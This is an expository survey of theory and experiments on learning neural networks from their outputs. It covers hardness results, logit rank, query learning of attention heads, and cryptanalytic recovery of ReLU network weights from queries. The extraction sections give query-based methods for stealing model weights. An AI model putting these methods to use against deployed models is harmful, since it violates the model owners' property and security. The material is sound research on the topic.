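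In one hardness result, the weights are drawn at random, and an adversary who knows them then chooses the input distribution. The learner sees random examples and succeeds if its predictor has a mean squared error of at most 1/10. If refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard, then for normally distributed weights no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed with probability 3/4 on every distribution the adversary might choose. The same holds for uniform weights, random signs and weight vectors with random directions.

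A K-SAT formula is a list of clauses about n true-or-false variables. Each clause requires at least one of K conditions, such as "variable 5 is true" or "variable 8 is false", to hold. When K = 3, a random assignment violates each clause with probability 1/8, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy m random clauses is 2^n(7/8)^m. This number falls below 1 once m exceeds about 5.2n, and random formulas with more clauses than that are almost always unsatisfiable. Refuting them means distinguishing them from satisfiable formulas. This gets easier as the number of clauses grows, because each clause is another chance to find a contradiction. The assumption is that for every power d, there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with n^d clauses.

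A proof can connect these formulas to learning by turning their clauses into labelled examples. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, some network of the right kind, with the assignment encoded in its weights, fits the labels. If the formula is random, the labels are close to coin flips and no learner can predict new ones. A successful learner could therefore be used to tell the two kinds of formula apart. An efficient learner uses at most n^d examples for some d, and K can be chosen large enough that n^d clauses are too few to refute a random formula.

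Random weights don't prevent this construction because the inputs can compensate for them. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1) and inputs (3, 1) receives the sum 4. If the weights become (2, 0.5), changing the inputs to (1.5, 2) keeps the sum at 4. More general changes of coordinates can make a fixed weight vector look like a random draw, with the opposite change applied to the inputs. An adversary who sees the weights can therefore choose inputs that keep the learning problem hard.

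Daniely and Vardi also conclude that any property of the weights that makes learning easy for every input distribution must be fairly uncommon among random networks. If at least nine in ten random networks had such a property, an algorithm that relied on it would succeed on most of them, which the theorem rules out. Trained networks could still have such a property.

### Random weights, with inputs fixed first

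Learning can be provably easy when the inputs can't be adapted to the weights. In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) fix any distribution over input vectors of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, before drawing the network's weights. They use a standard initialisation, in which each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to its layer. For any fixed depth and error ε, a polynomial-time algorithm learns the network from random examples with an average error of at most ε, as long as the hidden layers are wide enough.

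For a given input of length √d, the sum that enters a first-layer neuron is a normal random variable with variance d × (1/d) = 1. A polynomial can closely approximate max(0, z) over the values that a normal variable usually takes, though not for all z. Daniely and colleagues replace the nonlinear rule in every hidden neuron with such a polynomial and prove that the errors stay bounded from layer to layer. The whole network then behaves almost like one polynomial in the inputs.

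A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so ordinary regression can find them. With two inputs, a polynomial of degree 2 has the six terms 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and six suitable examples determine their coefficients. But with 784 inputs, there are about 300,000 terms of degree 2 or less, and about 16 billion of degree 4 or less.

This growth limits the theorem's practical use. If i is the number of layers of weights, L limits how steep the nonlinear rule can be and $\bar d$ is the number of inputs and neurons, the running time is at most

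$$\bar d^{\;O\left(\left(14(L+1)^3/\varepsilon\right)^{(i-1)2^{i-1}}\right)}$$

For a suitably scaled ReLU, L = √2. With ε = 0.1, the expression inside the O is about 4 million for one hidden layer and about 2 × 10^26 for two. For some smooth activations, including one resembling ReLU, the exponent depends only on a power of log(1/ε). Daniely and colleagues also show that the learning algorithm can be a standard method, SGD on a ReLU network, but their guarantee would still require an impractically large number of examples.

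The two theorems are compatible because the weights and inputs are chosen in opposite orders. When the weights are chosen after the inputs, the sums entering the neurons are typical values of a normal distribution for almost every input, and the polynomial approximation works. An adversary who already knows the weights can pick inputs for which those sums are unusual. The adversary in Daniely and Vardi's theorem can also use inputs that are longer by a factor of n^ε, for a small ε.

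### What depth changes

Adding a little randomness to the weights doesn't help as much as drawing them entirely at random. For networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, Daniely and colleagues cite efficient algorithms that work as long as no hidden neuron's weight vector is nearly a linear combination of the others. Awasthi and colleagues showed that adding a little random noise to arbitrary weights is enough to ensure this. But in an earlier paper, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved that depth-3 networks, which have two hidden layers, remain hard to learn from Gaussian inputs even after a small random perturbation of every weight.

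That proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. It is possible to design a network around this kind of function that stays hard to learn after small changes to its weights. Drawing all the weights at random is more like adding very large noise, which destroys the design.

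Completely random networks become hard again when they are very deep. Das and colleagues showed in 2019 that the learnability of random networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1 falls exponentially with depth for statistical-query algorithms. A calculation for wide layers gives the intuition. If two inputs to a layer have correlation ρ, their outputs have correlation

$$\rho' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

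A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33 after one layer, 0.22 after two and about 0.006 after ten. The answer to one input is then little help in predicting the answer to a similar input. When depth grows faster than log n, the correlation eventually falls below one over any fixed power of n, so a learner can't detect it from a polynomial number of reasonably accurate averages. Agarwal and colleagues extended the hardness result to other activations, including ReLU.

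This is consistent with the positive theorem, which keeps the depth fixed as the network gets wider. The running time of the theorem's algorithm grows extremely fast with each added layer. Neither result gives the depth at which random networks of practical size stop being learnable.

### The assumptions after October 2026

Several of these hardness results depend on problems that resemble 3-SAT. Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. Then OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported in *Computational Complexity* (2026). Anthropic also found a refutation. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms solve K-SAT for any fixed K in time

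$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

This is subexponential but far from polynomial. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 706,000. A polynomial-time algorithm with running time n^10 would need only about 2^199 steps.

The hidden constant is also large in the existing proofs. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) calculated that with a constant of 2, the general bound beats trying every assignment only for more than about 10^32 variables. They also found that one of OpenAI's proofs for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable guarantees no improvement over brute force unless the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. The algorithm may run faster than its proof guarantees, but the refutation does not provide a practical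 way to recover networks.

Daniely and Vardi's assumption is therefore still consistent with the known algorithms. The new algorithms decide any K-SAT formula in subexponential time, so they can refute random ones, but the assumption rules out only polynomial-time refutation. The known polynomial-time methods need many more clauses than the assumption allows. For K = 3, Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, put the requirement at about n^1.5 clauses.

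Parity helps explain why these methods need so many clauses. Of the seven ways to satisfy a clause with three conditions, four make an odd number of the conditions true. In a random choice among those four, any two conditions behave like independent coin flips, so a method that checks only pairs can't detect that the clause rules anything out. In the same way, the constraint in a clause with K conditions can be made undetectable to any method that checks fewer than K conditions at once. Chan and Xu describe results showing that, as a consequence, a broad family of methods needs about n^(K/2) clauses. For any fixed d, these methods therefore fail with n^d clauses once K is large enough, as the assumption requires.

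This doesn't prove that every polynomial-time method would fail. Chan and Xu found an efficient algorithm for a quantum version of random 3-SAT in a range where the classical problem still seems hard. The algorithm relies on quantum constraints that share a variable being potentially incompatible in a way that classical ones can't be. It doesn't transfer to ordinary K-SAT, but it disproved a natural analogue of an assumption close to the one Daniely and Vardi use.

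The depth-3 result has a similar status. If each output bit of a local generator depends on k bits of the seed, deciding whether any seed produces a given string is a k-SAT problem, which the new algorithms solve in subexponential time. The proof assumes only that the generator withstands polynomial-time tests, so this attack doesn't break the assumption.

*Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that parity with noise had a subexponential algorithm long before 2026. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method takes about 2^(O(n/log n)) steps at a fixed noise rate. For large n, that exponent is smaller than those of the new K-SAT algorithms. Researchers continued to assume that no polynomial-time method exists. The statistical-query bounds don't rely on that kind of assumption, so the refutation can't affect them.

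Some other learning results, including one about formulas built only from AND and OR, did assume ETH itself and no longer have that support. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds for other problems survive with slightly smaller exponents under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would refute all the unproven assumptions above, but it would also prove P = NP, which remains open.

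Even if the assumptions hold, these theorems can guarantee much less hardness than we expect of a cipher. *On Learning vs. Refutation* finds that an earlier proof by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz about DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) would give at best a quasipolynomial lower bound, something like n^(log n), even under the strongest plausible assumption about random K-SAT. For n = 1,000 that is about 10^30 steps, but it grows much more slowly than 2^n.

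### Logit rank

All the hardness results for networks so far concern learners that receive random examples or averages. But Chen, Klivans and Meka proved in 2021 that a learner with queries can approximate any ReLU network with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. Practical extraction methods also use queries. Deeper networks, however, can compute the keyed functions described earlier, so if pseudorandom functions exist, no query method can work efficiently on every network, and a guarantee for deep networks has to assume some structure.

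For language models, one candidate is low logit rank. A language model takes a text and gives a logit for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose each text is split into a history and a continuation. These define a matrix with one row for each history and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the continuation, shifted so that the logits in each context average zero. The logit rank is the rank of this matrix, the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others.

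For example, the logits of the token "yes" after three histories and three continuations might be:

| History | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 1 |

This part of the matrix has rank 2, because row C is twice row A plus row B. Someone who knows the first two rows needs only two entries from the third to work out the rest. The 2 gives the weight on A, the 5 then gives the weight on B, and the two weights give the final 1. In the same way, two suitable rows and two suitable columns, which contain 3,996 of the million entries, determine a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank 2.

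Low rank isn't enough for learning from examples. Suppose a model writes n random bits, then the parity of a hidden subset of them, and gets this last bit wrong a quarter of the time. Halfway through, the rest of the text depends on the history only through whether the subset has an odd or even number of ones so far. The matrix therefore has only two different rows, and its rank is at most 2. But each text is one example of parity with noise, so a learner that sees only these texts faces the problem assumed to be hard.

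Logit queries make this problem easy. The logits show which final bit the model assigns the higher probability, so the noise no longer matters. A learner can query the string of n zeros and then each string with a single 1. The more likely bit differs from the one for the all-zeros string exactly when the 1 is in the hidden subset, so 129 queries find a 128-bit secret.

In general the learner can't write down the whole matrix, because the number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the text. It has to use queries to find a small set of useful histories. In 2024, Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra gave an efficient method for a related class of models, in which the low-rank matrix contains the probabilities of whole continuations rather than logits. This class includes hidden Markov models, which generate text while moving at random between a few hidden states. Liu and Moitra's learner picks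 a history and receives a random continuation from the model.

A poor choice of histories magnifies small errors. Writing the row (0, 1) as a combination of (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) takes weights of −100 and 100, so an error in either row grows a hundredfold. Liu and Moitra's algorithm therefore looks for a barycentric spanner, a set of rows that can express the others with weights of bounded size. Errors can also build up as the copy generates successive tokens, and the algorithm limits this by repeatedly moving its estimate to a nearby valid probability distribution. Earlier work by Kakade and colleagues needed an extra condition on the target that this method does not require.

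In December 2025 Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty proved a similar result for logit rank. Their algorithm efficiently learns any model whose logit matrix is approximately low-rank, using queries that return logits. The approximation matters because a real language model's logit matrix is unlikely to have exactly low rank. The theorem makes no assumption about layers or weights, so it also covers models that aren't neural networks.

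The same three researchers had already found direct evidence of usable structure in trained models. They measured the matrices of a wide range of modern language models, using many prompts and responses, and found that low-rank matrices approximated them well. They also used this pattern to generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's logits after unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, much as rows A and B predict row C above.

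Some of that structure comes from the architecture, so it is present before training. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix, and the length of that list is called the model's width. If the continuation is empty, the rank of the logit matrix can't exceed the width, even in a model with random weights. The smallest GPT-2, for instance, has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

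This argument doesn't limit the rank for longer continuations, but even an untrained network can have low rank there. If an idealised network averages the vectors of all its tokens and computes logits linearly from the average, the history and the continuation make separate contributions that add up, so for texts of a fixed length the rank is at most one more than the width. Low logit rank therefore doesn't by itself show that training has made a model simpler, though it helps with recovery whatever its cause.

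### Attention with queries

Queries can also recover the weights themselves for attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Represent each token by a vector of d numbers. In a simple version with one attention head, the output for a sequence x₁, …, x_N is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_i\,(v\cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{x_i^\top W x_N}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top W x_N}}$$

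Here the vector v and the matrix W contain the weights. The last token determines how much attention αᵢ each token gets.

In a sequence with a single token, that token gets all the attention, so the output is v·x and d such queries determine v. Sequences of two tokens then determine W. For example, suppose d = 1 and the single token 1 gives the output 3, so v = 3. If the sequence (2, 1) gives 5.25 and α is the attention on the first token, then 3(2α + (1 − α)) = 5.25, so α = 0.75. The first token gets three times as much attention as the second, so e^W = 3 and W is about 1.10. In higher dimensions, each two-token query gives one linear equation in the d² entries of W, as long as the two tokens have different values of v·x.

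*Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, from January 2026, proves that about d² queries suffice to recover a single attention head exactly. In practice, the head's weight matrix W often has a low rank r, and a randomised algorithm then needs only about rd queries. For d = 768 and r = 64, that is roughly 49,000 queries instead of 590,000, ignoring constant factors. If the weights meet certain conditions on their size, they can also be estimated from slightly inaccurate outputs. When a ReLU network follows the attention head, one-token sequences bypass the attention and allow that network to be queried directly, so any method for learning it extends to the combination.

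With several heads, queries may not determine the weights uniquely. If two heads have the same W and their outputs are added, only the sum of their vectors v affects the answer, so no number of queries can recover each v separately, although functional recovery is still possible. The theorem also assumes the learner can input any vectors and observe a numerical output. A deployed language model usually accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and it has many layers of attention.

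### The missing assumption about training

None of these theorems assumes that the weights come from training. The positive result for random networks requires weights that are independent of the inputs, but gradient descent fits the weights to the inputs to lower the loss. Daniely and Vardi's theorem doesn't cover this case either, because there an adversary chooses the inputs based on the weights to make learning hard.

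Training could make networks easier to learn by giving them a property that is uncommon in random networks. When the starting weights are very small, some networks with one hidden layer end up with all their neurons pointing in a few directions. Daniely and Vardi's hardness result requires the number of neurons to grow faster than log n, whereas Daniely and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm for any constant number of ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs. A trained network whose hundreds of neurons point in only two directions would belong to the easy case. However, the proofs that training finds such networks cover only special data sets, and real inputs aren't Gaussian.

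Logit rank comes closer to connecting the theory to trained models, because researchers can measure it in a trained model without knowing how training produced it. But they can measure it only on the prompts and continuations they test, while the theorem assumes low logit rank for the model as a whole. To guarantee recovery for trained language models in general, someone would have to prove that training on ordinary text keeps the logit rank low.

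## Can exact weights be recovered from a trained network's answers?

The output of a ReLU network bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. Since 2019, researchers have used these bends to recover weights from small networks, in some cases with errors of about one in a billion. The main difficulty is finding inputs at which each neuron switches, and some neurons in trained networks almost never do.

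### From bends to weights

The two-neuron network from earlier shows how much a bend reveals:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\,2x-2) \;-\; 4\max(0,\,x-3)$$

Its slope is 0 below x = 1, 6 between 1 and 3, and 2 above 3. An outsider who finds both bends knows that one neuron switches at 1 and adds 6 to the slope, and that the other switches at 3 and subtracts 4. It is still unclear on which side of its bend each neuron is active, because 6 max(0, x − 1) and 6 max(0, 1 − x) both raise the slope by 6 at x = 1. The two neurons allow four combinations, which would give slopes of 0, −6, 4 and −2 at the far left. The actual slope there is 0, so both neurons are active to the right of their bends:

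$$f(x) = 6\max(0,\,x-1) \;-\; 4\max(0,\,x-3)$$

These weights match the originals except for the first neuron's free scale.

With two or more inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary instead of at a point. For example, 5 max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) has gradient (0, 0) on one side of the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2 and (15, 20) on the other. The jump in the gradient gives the ratio of the incoming weights, 3 to 4, and the position of the line gives the bias relative to those weights.

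The boundaries of deeper neurons are themselves bent. Suppose the first layer computes max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and a second-layer neuron switches where

$$\max(0,\,x_1) + 2\max(0,\,x_2) - 2 = 0$$

The boundary is the sloping line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 where both inputs are positive, and the horizontal line x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative. The two pieces meet at (0, 1), where the first neuron switches on or off. Someone who already knows the first layer can read the ratio of the second-layer weights, 1 to 2, from the sloping piece. The horizontal piece gives only the second weight, because the first neuron is off there. Recovering a deeper neuron therefore usually means combining several pieces of its boundary, each with different neurons active in the layer before.

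Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all ReLU networks, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, so the bends show which layer each neuron belongs to. If the boundaries of every two connected neurons also cross, the full set of boundaries determines the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to order and scale. The theorem assumes that the output bends at every boundary, which can fail if, for example, a whole layer is off. In practice, their algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

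### From two layers to eight

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues made this approach far more precise by treating the network like a cipher under attack. They compared their method with that of Jagielski and colleagues on a network with one hidden layer, and with Rolnick and Körding's on a network with two:

| Network | Queries, earlier method | Largest weight error | Queries, 2020 method | Largest weight error |
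|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, hidden layer of 128 | 1.2 million | 0.29 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 10 | 4.2 million | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | – | – | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The first network had about 100,000 weights, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for inputs between 0 and 1. The deepest network recovered had three hidden layers and 1,110 weights.

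These results required extensive access to the network. The outsider knew its architecture, could submit any list of numbers as input, and received the complete output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

Choosing the signs was a separate obstacle because a layer of n neurons has 2^n combinations, and the 2020 method could need to try all of them. For a layer of 30 neurons, this would have taken an estimated two months. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a faster test. It moves the input slightly to either side of a neuron's boundary, in the direction that affects this neuron most, and compares the changes in the output. The neuron contributes only on its active side, so that side should usually show the larger change. The test took about seven seconds on the same layer. They also applied it to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but assumed that each neuron's weights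 had already been recovered except for the sign.

Recovering those weights is harder in deep layers. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traced earlier failures to two problems. The first is that too few neurons may be active in an early layer. If only two first-layer neurons are active near some input, all later layers receive two independent signals there, so the equations for a neuron with three active inputs have many solutions. In the fourth layer of one network, only about 6% of the boundary points gave a unique answer. Liu and colleagues combined the sets of possible solutions from different points, which let them use at least 90% of the points. The second problem is that neurons in still deeper layers can produce consistent but false solutions, which have to be filtered out.

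With these changes, Liu and colleagues were the first to completely recover networks with eight hidden layers, although each layer had only eight neurons. Recovering a network trained on handwritten digits took under two hours and about 300 million queries, while one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs took about 20 hours and more than 900 million queries. They recovered 99.7% and 99.9%, respectively, of the weights that can affect the output.

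These percentages overstate how good the copies are. More than nine in ten of the digit network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The share recovered in each of its last four hidden layers was between 85% and 93%. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured coverage, the share of inputs whose output doesn't depend on any missing weight. It was about 75% for the digit network and 73% for the photograph network. Relative errors in the output were below 0.003% and 0.04% respectively on about three quarters of the inputs. The inputs were random points with each coordinate between −1,000 and 1,000, so these figures don't measure how closely the copies match the original networks on pictures.

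More queries can't recover some of the missing weights. A neuron may switch on or off only at inputs where one of its incoming neurons is off. Its boundary then carries no information about the weight between them, even if both neurons are active at other inputs and the weight matters there. One such weight in the seventh layer of the digit network affected 11% of inputs. When Liu and colleagues doubled the boundary points for this network, assuming all earlier layers were known, coverage rose only from 74.1% to 74.8%.

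### Networks trained on digits and on noise

Most early extraction experiments used networks trained on meaningless data. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, describe all the networks in the 2020 experiments this way, although the abstract of the 2020 paper describes the largest as trained on handwritten digits. Researchers call networks trained on meaningless data "random", even though their weights have been trained. Foerster and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes over randomly generated data.

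They then compared these networks with others trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. All had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of equal size. The table gives the average time, over four attempts, to recover the second hidden layer's weights up to scale and sign, assuming that the first layer was already known:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Trained on random data | Trained on MNIST |
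|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 s | 13 s |
| 16 | 7 s | 19 s |
| 32 | 23 s | 98 s |
| 64 | 135 s | 496 s or 4,650 s |
| 128 | 759 s or 1,041 s | – |

Where a cell has two times, they come from two networks trained in the same way with different random seeds. Extraction times for the two MNIST networks with 64 neurons per layer differed by a factor of nine, a larger ratio than between the faster of them and the network trained on random data. Times also varied between extraction runs on the same network, with standard deviations of roughly 390 and 1,260 seconds for these two networks. In the MNIST rows with a single time, the training seed differs from that of the random-data network. The only comparison with a matching seed is at 64 neurons, where the MNIST network took 34 times as long to extract as the random-data network.

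Networks trained on MNIST took longer to extract at every size tested, but two seeds are too few to estimate how much longer. Foerster and colleagues attribute the difference to weights that cluster more tightly around zero after training on real pictures, and to neurons that are rarely active. An outsider has to search longer for inputs at which such neurons switch on or off.

A mismatch between the queries and the training data may also contribute. The extraction method draws its initial queries from a normal distribution, and the random training data came from one too. But a network trained on digits has learned to distinguish inputs that look nothing like these queries. Some neurons that seem almost inactive during the search might switch often on pictures of digits. Starting the search from realistic pictures would test this.

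Foerster and colleagues found that the sign test was right for a larger share of neurons in networks trained on real data (MNIST and CIFAR-10) than in networks trained on random data. Neurons with close neighbours were difficult to test because a small change in the input that affects one also affects the others. Such neurons were more common in layers larger than the task needed.

When training starts from very small weights, gradient descent can align a layer's neurons along a few directions, which can make many of them close neighbours. If several neurons have the same boundary and are active on the same side of it, only their combined effect can be recovered from the network's output. Such training could make the function easier to recover but the individual weights impossible to recover.

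A few wrong signs can make the recovered network disagree with the original on many inputs. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, reversing one hard-to-determine sign in an early layer reduced agreement with the original to 94.5%. Reversing five reduced it to between 55% and 68%. A single wrong sign also prevents the next layer from being recovered, so the error can be detected. Foerster and colleagues suggest trying both signs for each doubtful neuron and keeping the combination for which the next layer's equations have a solution. Liu and colleagues avoid this search by using the reliable signs to solve for the doubtful ones.

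### Neurons that almost never switch

An interface that returns only a label still reveals the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. This surface is flat until it crosses a neuron's boundary, where the neuron switches on or off and the surface usually bends. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others described a method that recovers weights from these bends in polynomial time. It assumes that a reasonable number of queries will find bends for every neuron.

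Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this assumption in networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained five on MNIST, which averaged 94.7% test accuracy, and five on pictures of clothing, which averaged 84.8%. Using normally distributed random inputs, they measured how often the least often active neuron in each layer was active, and how often the least often inactive one was inactive. These rates fell exponentially with depth. They call a neuron persistent if it is almost always active, and dead if it is almost always inactive.

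If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). In a sample of a million bends, the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to this probability. A neuron that switches off once in a billion inputs would therefore take around a billion queries to find, and if switching becomes exponentially rarer with depth, the number of queries needed grows exponentially too.

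Leaving out a dead neuron does little harm because it contributes nothing on almost every input, but leaving out a persistent neuron, which almost always contributes, distorts the equations for the next layer. Ito and colleagues measured this effect by leaving out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and recovering neurons in the tenth. The error in the recovered weight directions fell as they added boundary points, then levelled off. Each doubling of the network's width reduced the error by a factor of between two and three, measured as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true and recovered directions.

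Liu and colleagues had argued that always-active neurons needn't be identified individually, because fitting the last layer absorbs their effect. But in the ninth-layer experiment, the missing neuron spoiled the recovery of the tenth layer, so fitting the last layer can come too late to correct for it.

Ito and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need the persistent neuron to switch. When a neuron is always active, its ReLU has no effect, so what it passes on is a linear function of the layer before it. A neuron in the following layer then switches where

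$$\sum_{i\ \text{switching}} v_i z_i \;+\; \Big(\sum_{j\ \text{persistent}} v_j w_j\Big)\cdot y \;+\; c \;=\; 0$$

Here y contains the outputs of the earlier layer, and the zᵢ are the outputs of the neurons that switch. The w's are the persistent neurons' incoming weights, the v's are the weights into the following neuron, and c combines the constants. Enough points on this boundary determine the coefficients of y and the zᵢ up to a common scale. If there is only one persistent neuron, the coefficients of y give the direction of its weights.

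If a network has several persistent neurons, only combinations of their weights can be recovered. Suppose two of them compute x₁ + x₂ + 100 and x₁ − x₂ + 100 for small inputs. A pair of linear units that compute x₁ and x₂ can give the next layer the same information if the later weights and biases are adjusted. The two versions give the same answers unless an input switches off one of the original neurons.

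Ito and colleagues tested this on the fourth layer of networks with 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer, where 1, 2 and 13 neurons respectively were persistent. In each case they recovered the right number of directions, and the subspace these span differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The copy has the same output as the original unless a neuron classified as persistent or dead leaves its usual state. If 100 such neurons each do so on at most one input in a billion, the outputs differ on at most one input in ten million. The attack therefore recovers the network's behaviour on nearly all inputs from the chosen distribution, but not its exact weights. Ito and colleagues describe the attack as theoretical because it assumes that the outsider can locate bends without numerical error.

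### Does training or depth cause the difficulty?

Depth can produce persistent neurons without any training. Consider a very wide ReLU network with the usual random starting weights and no biases, as in the experiments above before training. If the sums entering a neuron for two different inputs have correlation ρ, the correlation in the next layer is

$$\rho' = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

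ReLU layers make different inputs look increasingly alike. For two unrelated inputs, the correlation is 0 in the first layer, about 0.68 in the fifth, 0.85 in the tenth and 0.94 in the twentieth, so only a small part of a deep neuron's sum varies between inputs. In the previous section's random networks with outputs of +1 and −1, the correlation instead shrinks with depth.

If the common part is far from zero, the neuron hardly ever switches. About one neuron in twenty has a common part at least two standard deviations from zero. At exactly two standard deviations, a neuron would leave its usual state on about one input in 570 in the fifth layer, one in 1.6 million in the tenth and one in 10^16 in the twentieth. So the starting weights alone can account for an extremely rapid decline with depth. Ito and colleagues also measured an untrained network but drew no conclusion about whether training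 makes the decline faster or slower.

Extraction times suggest that depth also makes recovery harder. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with MNIST networks of 16 neurons per layer, recovering the second layer took 19 seconds in a network with two hidden layers and 470 seconds in one with eight. In the eight-layer network, they recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours, and none in the eighth. Part of the difficulty came from their method, since Liu and colleagues later recovered more than 99% of the relevant fourth-layer weights in a network of the same shape in about 40 minutes when given the earlier layers. Using their own estimates of the earlier layers, Liu and colleagues had to stop at the seventh.

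The activation function also affects how many weights can be recovered. Biswas and colleagues compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so a neuron with a negative sum still passes on a small signal. In the deepest layer of their largest networks trained on synthetic data, they recovered between 51 and 57 of 64 weight directions with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. The advantage was less consistent in other layers and architectures.

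Depth isn't always a problem, however. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported no persistent neurons in their network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. The MNIST comparison, which used the same architecture, also suggests that training on real data adds a separate difficulty. To separate the effects of depth and training, researchers would need to extract the same networks before and after training, using several seeds and depths. Rolnick and Körding reported that their algorithm worked on both trained and untrained networks, but they recovered at most two layers.

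### Training a student and identifying its neurons

Martinelli, Simsek and colleagues took a different approach in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023). They trained several student networks, each with more neurons than the target, on the target's answers, and then looked for neurons that the students had in common. Suppose one student has neurons with incoming weights (3, 4), (6, 8) and (1, −7), and another has (1.5, 2) and (−5, 2). The weights (3, 4), (6, 8) and (1.5, 2) are multiples of one another, so both students share that direction, and it probably belongs to the target. The other directions probably come from the students' random starting weights.

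Because this method doesn't search for bends, it also works with smooth activation functions. Martinelli and colleagues recovered trained networks with one or more hidden layers, and their reconstructed layers were less than 10% larger than the originals. The method requires gradient descent to find the target's neurons. Barbier and colleagues' experiments with teacher and student networks showed that training can get stuck before finding them. The students' extra neurons are meant to make that less likely.

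A student can also match the target's answers without sharing its neurons. Biswas and colleagues measured agreement and weight recovery separately:

| Target | Weight directions recovered | Agreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, synthetic data | 139 of 256 | 100% |
| Leaky ReLU network, CIFAR-10 | 807 of 832 | 58.3% |

On the synthetic task, fitting just the output layer of the partly recovered network to the target's labels raised its agreement with the target from 14% to 100%. That score mostly reflects an easy task with well-separated classes. An ordinary student trained only on labels also reached 100%, and on inputs spread more widely than the training data, the partly recovered network agreed with the target only 43% of the time.

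The CIFAR-10 copy had nearly all the right directions, but in an average layer only 54% of the recovered neurons had the correct sign, barely better than guessing. The copy still agreed with the target on more test pictures than an ordinary student, which agreed on 52.9% of them.

In the intended setting, the outsider sees only labels, but the extraction stage in the experiments also had access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and true weights in earlier layers. When Biswas and colleagues removed one form of assistance, the number of directions accepted in a synthetic-data ReLU network fell from 142 to 24. The results show that agreement and weight recovery do not always occur together, but they do not show that labels alone would be enough to recover these networks.

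### What current methods require

Every complete recovery described here that used boundaries was of a small, fully connected network. The deep layers of these networks contain tens or hundreds of weights, compared with millions in those of a language model. Liu and colleagues could separate most of the fourth-layer neurons in a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons, but combining information from many boundary points takes a lot of computation at that width. The boundary methods also need piecewise linear activation functions. Many language models use smooth ones, which have no exact bend to find.

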